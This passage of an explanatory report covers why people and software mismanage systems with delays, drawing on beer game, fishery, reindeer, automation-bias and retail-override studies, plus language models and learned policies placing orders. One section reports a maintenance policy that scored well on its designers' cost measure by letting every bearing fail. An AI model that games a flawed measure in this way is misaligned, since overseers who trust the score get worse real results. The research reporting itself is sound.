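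The coordination theory doesn't fully explain why people order extra. When the other players were computers following the best rule, players had no reason to distrust their teammates, yet 69% still strayed from ordering four cases before anything had changed. They may have reacted less strongly to a shortage afterwards. The median α, which measures that reaction, fell in every version, though the evidence for this is weak. In a simulation that still neglected the pipeline, lowering α from 0.47 to 0.28 reduced the factory's first peak from 16 cases to 10.

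The two explanations are therefore compatible. Either distrust or a liking for spare stock makes people order extra, and neglect of the pipeline then turns a small excess into large swings. But nine of the 40 people with automated partners didn't neglect the pipeline, and ordered four cases every week. The formula can't estimate β for someone whose orders never vary, so the median of 0.14 describes only people who made at least one mistake.

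Most of the players were undergraduates, but Croson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which supply chain managers played the game and showed similar swings and similar neglect of the pipeline. The version with the announced rule is perhaps the most relevant for a checker, because it shows that people can know they should count the pipeline and still not do it when they choose a number.

### Longer delays and stronger feedback

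Most of the evidence suggests that people do worse as delays get longer, as expected if delay is what makes these systems hard to control. Some evidence doesn't fit this pattern. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), people had to keep a stock under control while their own actions also affected the disturbance they were trying to offset. Diehl varied the strength and delay of this feedback. People performed worse when the feedback was stronger, whether it amplified or opposed the disturbance, but he couldn't show that the length of the delay mattered.

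Diehl and Sterman (1995) studied the question again in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*. Größler, Bleijenbergh and Vennix (2011) reviewed both studies in *10 years on average doesn’t mean 10 years in any case* and concluded that performance drops as delays grow, though they call the results partly mixed. *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, a study of an inventory game, found almost the opposite of Diehl's early result. Longer delays lowered players' scores, but feedback didn't. Stronger feedback even raised them, but only because of a quirk in how the game measured performance. Feedback can thus make a task harder or easier depending on what it connects, so these studies can't show whether it matters more than delay.

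Knowing about a delay doesn't necessarily help people adjust for it. Größler and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer in which people directed crews fighting a simulated forest fire. In some versions, the crews responded late or their reports arrived late. People gave orders much as they did without a delay, even when the instructions had told them about the delay.

People also tend to imagine that a delayed effect arrives all at once. Größler and colleagues asked 71 students to advise a university where 33 of the 300 professors were women. The students chose what share of new professors should be women and estimated how long it would take to have equal numbers of women and men. About half read that every professor stays for exactly ten years, and the rest read that professors stay for ten years on average, with some leaving early and others staying much longer.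 Varied lengths of stay make the change more gradual, but the two groups gave similar answers, which fitted the fixed ten years better. Students whose plans could reach the target underestimated the time needed by 9.3 years on average.

This was a small preliminary study, but an operator could make the same mistake with a well-mixed tank. The operator might expect an adjustment to take full effect after the average time material spends in the tank, then make another adjustment when the effect is smaller than expected.

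*Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) tested feedback in a task closer to running a company. In a **microworld**, a simplified computer simulation of a real system, 122 students, most from MIT's management school, each launched a new product. Every quarter for ten simulated years, they set its price and a target for production capacity. New capacity took a year on average to come into use. Buyers recommended the product to others, so sales grew faster and faster until most potential customers had bought it. Sales then fell to the level of replacement purchases, and a company that had kept expanding was left with factories it couldn't use.

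In notes from a first attempt, one student described raising the capacity target to 500,000 units and vowing never to add more. The student made the same vow at 1 million and 1.5 million, then raised the target to 5 million when demand had already begun to flatten. The student wrote "Fire the CEO" in quarter 21, by which time the company had lost $475 million.

Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple rule that targeted half the market, projected sales at their latest growth rate, and set the price 25% above cost. The rule did not account for the market filling up, but it earned more than the students in 492 of 565 trials. The gap was wider where feedback was stronger. When buyers rarely recommended the product and often replaced it, students earned an average of $605 million and the rule $922 million. When buyers often recommended it and rarely replaced it, the students lost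 $121 million and the rule earned $229 million. The researchers had tuned the rule on these same markets, which gave it an advantage, but they found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

The students managed up to five markets each and received complete results after every quarter. On average they earned 13% of the rule's profit in the first market and 63% in the fifth. But they did not get better at coping with strong feedback. Their decisions suggest they had learned roughly how big the market would become. They built for that size and paid less attention to current sales, which worked only because the potential market was the same every time.

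Some of the difficulty may come from how these tasks present information. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers argue in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* that people in earlier experiments may have struggled because they saw their results in tables. In their inventory task, people who saw graphs performed better than people who saw tables, although those with tables showed more sign of learning. Paich and Sterman's students could plot any figure they liked, so tables alone don't explain their results.

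### A fishery and a herd without rivals

Fish stocks and grazing land recover slowly. A common explanation for their decline is the tragedy of the commons, in which each of the many people sharing a resource has a reason to take more before others do. The Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes tested whether people would manage such a resource well without rivals.

*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) describes an experiment in which 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each had sole control of a simulated fish stock. On average, they built 60% more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. Their background makes inexperience with the subject a less convincing explanation for these errors than it would be for students.

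In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes asked 48 people to set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier herds had badly overgrazed the lichen that the animals eat. All of them allowed too many reindeer, and on average they achieved 29% of the income possible under the best policy. People who received exact figures on how fast lichen regrows achieved 43%, compared with about 15% for those who didn't. Information about how the lichen stock works had no significant effect by itself.

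Moxnes thinks most people had a static mental model, in which a herd of a given size corresponds to a given amount of lichen, so they expected the lichen to hold steady as long as the herd did. This is a form of stock-flow failure, because the lichen holds steady only if it grows as fast as the animals eat it.

A later version of the task shows how misleading this can be. The owner starts with 1,850 reindeer and lichen 24.4 millimetres thick. Each animal removes 0.004 millimetres a year, so the herd removes 7.4. The lichen never grows by more than 5 millimetres a year, so if the herd stays the same size, the lichen gets thinner by at least 2.4 millimetres every year. It grows fastest at a thickness of 30 millimetres, when it can feed 1,250 animals indefinitely. The quickest way to reach that thickness is to remove the whole herd for a year and bring in 1,056 animals the next.

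Removing the herd looks disastrous to someone with a static mental model. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes tested whether people would follow advice to do it. Participants read the opinions of two human experts. One recommended keeping 1,800 animals, and the other recommended removing the whole herd and rebuilding it as the lichen recovered. For some participants, the second expert blamed the previous owner's greed. For others, he explained that the animals were eating more lichen than grew.

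| Advice | Average herd in the first year | Lichen after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,701 | 12 mm |
| Keep the herd, or remove it because of past greed | 1,240 | 25 mm |
| Keep the herd, or remove it because grazing exceeds growth | 1,450 | 19 mm |
| Best policy | 0 | 30 mm |

The correct advice helped, but even the more persuasive version closed only about a quarter of the gap between the herd size people would otherwise have kept and the right one. They had some reason to be cautious, since nobody told them which expert was right. The people without advice had taken part in an earlier experiment, so differences between the groups may also explain some of the improvement. In Moxnes, *Challenges for sustainability*, before the experiment introduced competing, misleading advice, expert advice to act early counteracted people's habit of waiting to see what happens.

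The effect of the explanation based on grazing and growth seemed to depend on what people already knew. Among those who read it, military personnel on a logistics course kept an average of 1,635 animals in the first year, while students who had spent 9 to 15 hours learning about stocks, flows and simple feedback kept an average of 1,294.

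## How machine recommendations go wrong in the same systems

In Moxnes's reindeer experiment, the advice came from human experts. Software can give bad advice too, and its typical mistakes depend on how it produces recommendations. An optimiser uses a model of the system to search for the best sequence of actions over a set period. A learned policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, which a program develops by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A language model generates an answer from a description of the situation.

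### Costs beyond the horizon

An optimiser counts only the costs that fall within a certain period, called its horizon. Suppose a plant can postpone maintenance on a pump until a planned shutdown 12 weeks away. Postponing it saves 8 a week, but without maintenance the pump will break down in week 10, which costs 100.

| Horizon | Savings counted | Breakdown cost counted | Result of postponing |
|---|---|---|---|
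| 8 weeks | 64 | 0 | +64 |
| 9 weeks | 72 | 0 | +72 |
| 10 weeks | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| 12 weeks | 96 | 100 | −4 |

With an 8-week horizon, the optimiser wrongly recommends postponing, and a checker who goes through its figures will find no mistake. Extending the horizon to nine weeks makes postponing look even better.

Replanning at regular intervals reduces this problem. *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) describes the usual method, called a **rolling horizon**. The software plans a short period ahead, the operator carries out only the first step, and the software then plans again with new data. Grid operators keep the horizon short because longer plans take too long to compute and distant forecasts are unreliable. In the pump example, the 8-week plan covers the breakdown by week 3, and the software changes its advice. That is soon enough if a mechanic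 can service the pump immediately. But if the job needs a part that takes eight weeks to arrive, a part ordered in week 3 arrives in week 11, after the breakdown. The horizon therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to arrange the remedy.

The same distortion affects models that plan national energy systems over decades. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it an **end effect**. Near the end of the planning horizon, these models favour gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over wind turbines and hydropower, which repay their cost over many years. Modellers can credit each plant with its remaining value at the end, but this only partly corrects the bias. They can also discount later costs, which makes the end of the horizon matter less to early decisions but also gives less weight to real costs that arrive late. At 5%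 a year, a cost of €1,000 in 2050 counts as only €142 in 2010.

Learned policies can have a similar weakness, because their training usually discounts later costs. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared a planner with learned policies on a simulated maintenance task based on recordings of six real bearings that ran until they failed. One crew could service one bearing at a time, at a cost of 25, and the penalty for a failure ranged from 100 to 10,000. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead but had a strict rule against failures, and no bearings failed. Its short horizon was enough because a service took only one step. A policy trained with deep Q-learning did almost no maintenance. All six bearings failed at every penalty up to 5,000, and an average of 5.7 failed at 10,000.

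Lee and colleagues suggest that discounting gave the policy an effective horizon of about 100 steps, while even the shortest-lived bearing lasted 515. They call this explanation plausible but unproven, and extending the horizon to about 1,000 steps changed little. The cost measure may explain more. It added a cost for every step a bearing ran, added nothing further once it had failed, and did not count the work it did. At a penalty of 5,000, letting everything fail cost 37,534, while the planner's schedule cost 49,176. Letting everything fail became more expensive than the schedule only at a penalty of 10,000. At the lower penalties, the policy scored well on the measure its designers had chosen, so a checker would have had to question the measure itself.

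### When the simulator doesn't match the system

Engineers train policies in simulators because trial and error on a working plant is slow and dangerous. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, such a policy may fail on the real machine because the simulator was inaccurate from the start or because the machine has changed since, for example through radiation damage. Delays on the real machine can also differ from those in the simulator. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) notes that even small modelling errors or delays can make a learned policy unstable on real equipment.

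The result can also be a steady error that is harder to notice. Suppose a policy for the warehouse has learned to count the pipeline correctly with the usual three-week delivery time, and the supplier then starts taking four weeks. One week passes without a delivery, so the shelf drops from 20 units to 10 while the number on order rises from its normal 20 to 30. The policy treats the additional 10 as a surplus that will soon refill the shelf:

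order = 10 + ½ × (20 − 10 − 10) = 10

It keeps recommending the usual 10 units a week, and the stock stays at 10 instead of returning to 20. A checker who raises the order because the shelf looks low would be right this time, although the same change was a mistake after the leak. To tell the two situations apart, the checker needs to know how long deliveries now take.

Engineers can prepare a policy for such changes by varying the simulator's settings during training. This helps with delays in the range they thought to include.

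### Language models in the beer game

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects a supply chain. It compared the costs when language models played all four positions in the beer game with the costs when more than 100 Georgia Tech students played under the same conditions.

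The best version had costs up to 80% lower than the student teams'. It used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, with a spending limit, improved instructions and a program that shared selected information among the positions. Without these additions, the same model's costs were still 77% lower than the students', and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower. Older models had costs about twice as high as the students'.

The researchers also ran the game 30 times with each of three models, keeping the instructions and customer demand the same. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation as a percentage of the average cost.

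| Model, without additions | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

The reported savings imply that student teams averaged costs of between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's average cost was therefore lower than the students', but its worst run cost more than a typical student team's.

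The differences between runs grew along the chain. In a given week, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The differences also grew over time, because a slightly larger order early in the game changes the stock, backlog and pipeline that the models use to decide later orders. Long and colleagues call this instability the **agent bullwhip**. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

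Asking a model the same question many times and using its most frequent answer is a common way to get steadier results. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order, but the runs varied as much as before. They conclude that the models lacked a consistent ordering rule and made systematic errors, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting orders already in the pipeline. Getting the same recommendation twice therefore gives a checker little evidence that it is right.

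Additional training worked better. After the researchers trained one shared version of Qwen-3 4B in all four positions on simulated demand, its average cost fell to 952 and the variation to 13%. But when they trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the chain performed worse than it had without training.

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) found even larger differences between runs in a similar game. In one case, GPT-6 Luna played twice with the same customer demand and the same fire at the supplier's plant. The variance of the supplier's production orders was 8 times that of customer demand in one run and 134 times in the other. The study used only three demand patterns, too few to show how a particular model responds to a fire. The program also recorded an order of zero when a model failed to answer, so a checker would have seen a recommendation to order nothing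 when the model had made no recommendation.

### Do newer models count the pipeline?

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, in the beer game. The models gave too little weight to incoming goods in every version, even when they could see the stock and backlog at every position. When the researchers gave one position above the retailer a model that was better at reasoning, that position's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. Two policies learned by trial and error also neglected incoming goods, so the problem isn't limited to language models. A simple formula that followed demand and subtracted incoming goods avoided the problem.

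Results with newer models are mixed. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compared four of them with a textbook rule that each day orders enough to bring stock plus undelivered orders back to a fixed target. It also included the ordering formula with the average settings Sterman estimated from his human players.

| Who or what places the orders | Share of the pipeline counted | Cost above the textbook rule |
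|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At most 27% | 77% |
| Formula based on Sterman's players | 34% | 116% |

All four models had lower costs in the game than the human-like formula, though Sterman estimated the formula's settings in a somewhat different game. Three of the models also took more account of goods already on the way than his players did. At two of the four positions, Sonnet ordered more when more goods were on the way. The models faced only ten demand patterns and ran at a low reasoning setting, so longer reasoning might change the results.

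Joo and colleagues then added a warning on day 11 that a typhoon might close the import port on day 17. Goods took four days to arrive, so the importer had to order on day 11 or 12 to build up stock in time. The Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains ordered about two to four times as many extra units as an ordering rule that covered the expected shortage. Sonnet's importer also ordered extra while the port was closed. The warning raised costs for the Opus and Sonnet chains under all ten demand patterns, while the smaller increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance.

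The reasons the models gave would not have alerted a checker. For example, Sonnet's retailer explained that a possible closure justified ordering slightly more than average demand. That is reasonable for one day, but the retailer did it day after day without subtracting the extra units already on order, which is how the warehouse planner overshot. A checker who judges each order separately would probably approve them all.

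Language models can also overlook other costs that appear later. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven models each ran a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The researchers reported only each model's best run. GPT-5.5 had the best result, but it started with 30,000 and ended with a net worth of 24,351, while a fixed set of rules with access to hidden data ended with 131,510. GPT-5.5 had looked up all the important information before 97% of its orders and price changes, so missing facts can't explain most of the gap. The models tended to choose suppliers by price, which they could see immediately, and to overlook poor quality, which showed up later in returns and bad reviews.

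A language model can also write an ordering rule instead of choosing each order. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol wrote a rule that estimates how much stock will be left just before the new order arrives, including stock already ordered but not yet delivered. On the test problems, it did slightly better than a strong published rule. Such a rule gives the same answer for the same inputs, and engineers can test it before anyone uses it.

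### Limits on what the software can do

Companies can limit the damage from a bad recommendation by capping orders or spending. Long and colleagues limited total spending in the beer game to twice total customer demand. For Qwen-3 4B, this reduced the average cost by 22%, the highest cost by 45%, and the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because elsewhere in the paper they report a saving of only 3% for this model, and a real company wouldn't know total demand in advance.

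A limit has to match the error it is meant to prevent. After the leak in the warehouse, a good plan was to order 22 units and then 10 a week, for a four-week total of 52. The planner who ignored the pipeline ordered 16, 16, 16 and 13, for a total of 61. A limit of 20 units per order would block the good plan and allow the bad one, while a limit of 55 units over four weeks would block only the bad one.

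A limit can also be too loose to matter. In Amar's game, customers bought about 12 units per period and no order could exceed 60, the capacity of a truck. The language models' orders swung wildly, but the game never blocked one for exceeding that limit. The game's cash and production limits blocked only 9 of the models' 864 decisions.

Lee and colleagues tried a different kind of limit. When any working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left, the maintenance policy had to service something, but not necessarily that bearing. With a learning method called PPO and the lowest failure penalty, this rule cut the average number of failures from 5.2 to 2.0 but more than tripled the total cost. With deep Q-learning, five of the six bearings still failed.

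### Errors that the checker shares

In these simulations, recent language models often manage stock better than people do, and a textbook rule does better still. A checker with the usual human habits could therefore make the results worse. In week 2 after the leak, for example, a checker who ignores the pipeline would raise a correct recommendation of 13 units to 16. If the software also ignored the pipeline, it would recommend 16, and the same checker would approve the order.

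People are more likely to catch the software's errors when they wouldn't make the same ones themselves. They would probably notice an order ten times the normal size, and they may know that a supplier has slowed down before anyone updates the simulator.

None of these studies had people check the software's orders, so the overlap in errors is inferred from separate experiments. The overlap also depends on the model. A checker who neglects the pipeline is more likely to reject good advice from GPT-6.1 Terra, which counts most of it, and to accept bad advice from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which counts little of it.

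## What people do with a recommendation before acting on it

Other researchers have put a person between the software and the system and recorded whether that person stopped the bad advice and let the good advice through. To study why people accept bad advice, researchers need an aid that gives a wrong answer at a moment they choose, so they usually script it. The main experiments on this error used simple scripted aids from around 2010. The main experiment on rejecting good advice used a neural network, because the advice had to be better than what most people would do on their own.

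Psychologists have two terms for relying on a machine too much. **Complacency** means monitoring or checking it too little. **Automation bias** means using its advice as a substitute for properly examining the other available information, which can lead people to accept wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both and concludes that they overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners.

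### A life-support system with a fallible adviser

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the same experiment in more detail, along with an earlier one.

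The system normally kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically. When something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, a red alarm came on and the aid displayed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. The students had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it. As side tasks, the students recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared.

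To measure checking, the researchers hid the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs. A student had to click on a reading to see it, and it disappeared again after ten seconds. The computer logged every click, so the researchers knew what each student had opened between the alarm and the decision. They had also worked out which readings someone would need in order to confirm each diagnosis, which gave them a simple score:

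checking score = necessary readings opened ÷ all necessary readings

A student who opened three of four necessary readings scored 75%.

At the end of the session, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis. By then, half the students had received 5 correct diagnoses and half had received 20. In each half, some students had also seen the aid fail once at the start. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis.

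| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Aid had never failed | Aid had failed once, at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference is probably not due to chance, but it is based on only 11 mistakes. Nearly all of it comes from the shorter session. Among students who had received 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 3 and 2. An early failure may therefore protect people only temporarily, although the groups are too small to show this.

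The checking scores were more encouraging. In the longer session, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap lasted the full two hours. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before. This result is one reason to train people with deliberate failures.

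Manzey and colleagues expected a reinforcing loop in which each correct diagnosis would raise students' trust, students would check a little less, and, when nothing bad happened, they would check less still. Trust did rise while the aid kept working, but the students didn't open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on, and those who had received 20 correct diagnoses made no more mistakes than those who had received 5. The loop may need more time than a laboratory session allows, as the researchers point out that such habits usually develop over months or years at work.

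### Three routes to the same mistake

As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Comparing the answers with the log showed them how each of the 11 students had come to accept the wrong diagnosis.

Six had checked incompletely. They had left at least one necessary reading unopened.

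Four people had opened every necessary reading without taking it in. Three of them reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower than normal. They would have seen a normal flow if the aid had been right, so they seem to have remembered what they expected. The fourth couldn't recall how two of the readings compared.

One student had discounted the evidence. He correctly reported all the contradictory readings but had followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason for doing so.

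Poor memory is unlikely to explain the second group, because only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall everything they had checked.

The earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues had a similar result. Of its 56 engineering students, 14 worked without an aid and 42 used one of three versions. The first version only named the fault, the second also listed what to do about it, and the third carried out the repair once the student agreed. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. The share did not differ significantly between versions, ranging from 36% to 50%. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

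Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. The students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, perhaps because the contradiction made them stop and think. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. A record of which screens a checker opened is therefore weak evidence that the checker considered what was on them.

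These students also checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% for the hardest faults, which they could confirm only by changing something in the system and watching how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repair for them were the most likely to skip this test. In a slow system, such a test could take hours, so people would have even more reason to skip it.

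When the aid worked, students using it diagnosed almost all the faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students working by hand, and they were faster. A company that removed such an aid to stop people from accepting wrong recommendations would have more ordinary mistakes.

Professionals are also susceptible to wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail of an aircraft. An aid that identified the problem helped them when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the aircraft's movement contradicted the advice. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do.

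Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The students' behaviour fits the conclusion about instructions, since all of them had heard the warning to check. But those who had experienced a failure made fewer mistakes, so experience can probably reduce the bias without removing it.

### When the evidence is not on the screen

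When the aid was wrong in either life-support experiment, participants could find the proof on screen with one click. Every fault had its own symptoms, and the readings clearly contradicted the false diagnosis. A repair took 60 seconds, and the alarm stayed red if it was the wrong one, so participants also saw the consequences quickly.

In a system with long delays, a person may check all the information shown with a recommendation and still miss an error. Suppose a warehouse's supplier has slowed down, but the ordering software still uses the old delivery time. The figures for stock and open orders are correct, and the software's recommendation follows from them, so a planner who reads and understands everything on the ordering screen will find nothing wrong. The planner can discover that the delivery time is out of date only by comparing the dates of past orders with the dates they arrived.

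The three routes to error would probably look different there too. Incomplete checks should be more common, because the checker has to know about facts stored elsewhere. Discounting should also be more common, and harder to criticise. A student who discounted a nitrogen reading in the life-support system was ignoring a measurement, whereas a grid operator who discounts a colleague's doubts about tomorrow's sunshine is choosing between two forecasts and may be right.

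These are inferences, since neither experiment varied how long the evidence took to appear. They suggest that the students' error rates are more likely to underestimate than overestimate the error rates in a slow system. But experienced operators might make fewer errors than students, especially if they know which of the software's inputs tend to go out of date.

### Changing a good plan

In spring 2023, 150 students at Tilburg University played a supply chain game, and most of them had a capable adviser for part of it. *Report on 'Bringing Algorithms to Practice'* (van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, 2024) describes the experiment, and the slides *Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning* (Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan) give further figures.

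The players supplied smartphones to the Netherlands and Germany and game computers to the Netherlands. In each of ten rounds, they had six tokens to spend on parts or finished products. They also decided how many products to assemble and how many phones to send to Germany. They learned what customers wanted only at the end of the round. Electronics took time to arrive, so players had to order them before they knew how many they would need.

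The adviser was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. It proposed a complete plan for each round, which players could preview, apply with one click, or change. They received little information about how it worked. In an earlier trial, it had scored higher than about 50 people who faced the same customer demand, so its plans were good on average.

Players changed 50.3% of the plans. Of the 116 players who had the adviser in at least one game, 13 always followed it (11%, which the slides misprint as 13%). Players changed some decisions within a plan much more often than others.

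| Decision | How often players changed it |
|---|---|
| Buy electronics | 25.3% |
| Buy phone cases | 18.5% |
| Buy finished phones | 15.4% |
| Buy computer cases | 14.2% |
| Buy finished computers | 9.2% |
| Assemble phones | 8.8% |
| Assemble computers | 8.8% |

Players changed the electronics order, which had the sourcing delay, more than any other decision. This is expected of people who overlook goods already on the way, because advice that allows for those goods looks wrong to them. But the experiment doesn't establish that the delay was the reason. The game had two kinds of case and only one kind of electronics, so players probably ordered electronics in larger numbers and had more room to change the amount.

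Players who made larger changes scored lower, even after the researchers controlled for the round and customer demand. The estimated effect was small. Each additional unit of change was associated with a loss of 0.005 points per round, compared with a typical score of about 2.5. Part of this correlation may arise because weaker players changed more. People with a more positive attitude to AI or more experience of the game made fewer changes. Scores on a short reasoning test made no significant difference.

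Everyone played three games, the first without the adviser. Different groups then had it in the second game, the third, both or neither.

| Group | Players | Adviser in game 2 | Adviser in game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | No | No |
| Learning | 39 | Yes | No |
| Experienced | 38 | No | Yes |
| AI-able | 39 | Yes | Yes |

The only significant gain over the baseline group came in the second game, when the AI-able group averaged 26.2 points and the baseline group 24.8. The Learning group also had the adviser in that game and had played under the same conditions as the AI-able group up to that point, but it did not score significantly higher than the baseline group, which makes the gain less certain. In the third game, the AI-able group averaged 25.6 and the baseline group 25.5.

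Van Jaarsveld and colleagues conclude that the adviser helps only less experienced players, since people without it had caught up by the third game. It is less clear why an adviser that beat unaided people gave practised players no advantage. They may have cancelled out its benefit by changing its plans, or they may do nearly as well as the adviser on their own. The researchers intend to calculate what each player would have earned by following every plan, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Random differences in customer demand between players may also have hidden a modest benefit.

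The experiment also tested whether people learned from the adviser. Between the first and third games, the Learning group improved by 2.5 points on average and the baseline group by 2.9, so seeing the plans in the second game gave no measurable benefit. The researchers also checked whether players had learned to allow for the delay in getting electronics, but the two groups spent similar shares of their tokens on electronics in the first three rounds. Players had only ten rounds to learn from the adviser, which never explained its plans, but they did have the chance to see how a good policy handles a delay and apparently didn't copy it.

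### Overrides in shops

Companies often let staff override software that orders stock or sets prices. The software records both its proposal and the final decision, so researchers can study thousands of overrides. These records are less useful for studying when people wrongly accept a proposal, because a bad proposal approved without thought looks the same in them as a good one that was carefully checked.

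*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three shops of an upmarket European supermarket chain. Deliveries arrived two to four days after an order. Staff could raise or lower every amount the software proposed, and the study examined what they did after a product sold out.

Staff became more likely to cut the proposed order after running out of a product. The study attributes this to **censorship bias**, in which people treat sales as if they were demand, even though a shop can't sell what it doesn't have. Suppose customers want 10 ready meals a day and the shop receives 30 to last five days. The meals sell out after three days, so the records show average sales of 6 a day. Software of this kind typically estimates the sales missed from sales on the days before the shelf was empty, so it proposes 50 meals for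 the next five days. Someone who reads the records as demand would think 30 is plenty. If they cut the order to 30, the meals will sell out again, and the records will again show sales of 30.

After accounting for other influences, staff were 1.9 percentage points more likely to cut a proposed order if the product had recently sold out, compared with a normal rate of 8.6%. They reacted more strongly when a proposal was large compared with the past week's orders. The estimated risk of the product selling out before the next delivery was 37% when staff cut an order after a recent stockout, and 15% when they cut one at other times. The cuts don't explain all of this gap, since a product that has just sold out is more likely to sell out again regardless of the order size.

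Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced software that recommended how far to cut prices in its end-of-season sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised revenue from the sales by 5.8%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% where franchises ran them.

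Many managers seem to have kept to their old method, which used the time needed to sell what was left:

weeks to sell out = stock left ÷ last week's sales

Under the old method, managers cut the price if the stock would last longer than the rest of the sale at the current rate of sales. Suppose a shop has 600 shirts, sells 100 a week at €20, and has four weeks left. The stock would last six weeks, so the old method calls for a cut. If a price of €12 raised sales to 150 a week, the shop would sell every shirt and earn €7,200. At €20, it would earn €8,000 and have 200 shirts left over. Software that maximises revenue would keep the price at €20, but a manager watching the stock would see the unsold shirts.

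The data fit this account. The longer a product would take to sell out, the more likely managers were to depart from the recommendation. They often cut prices that the software recommended keeping. Zara later added the expected revenue to the screen, which made no significant difference by itself. When it also showed a figure for comparison, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often.

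### Overrides that helped

Some overrides improve on the software. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied orders for 19,417 combinations of product and shop at another supermarket chain. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The goods then arrived earlier than necessary, which raised the costs that the software counted, but the managers also considered the work of unpacking and shelving, which the software ignored. The results suggest that their changes were improvements. The researchers then built the managers' habit into an ordering rule, which spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar amounts of stock.

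In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how profit changed when managers at a car parts retailer could override the software's decisions. Overall, the overrides made those decisions significantly less profitable. Managers did worse than the software on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that newer products have shorter sales histories, so the software has less to learn from and a manager's knowledge of the market is more valuable.

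The largest experiments took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Its software sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can replace that discount with a larger one. The managers know about trends the software can't detect, but they choose one discount for all countries, while the software can vary it by country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) randomly blocked some of these overrides without telling the managers who had proposed them.

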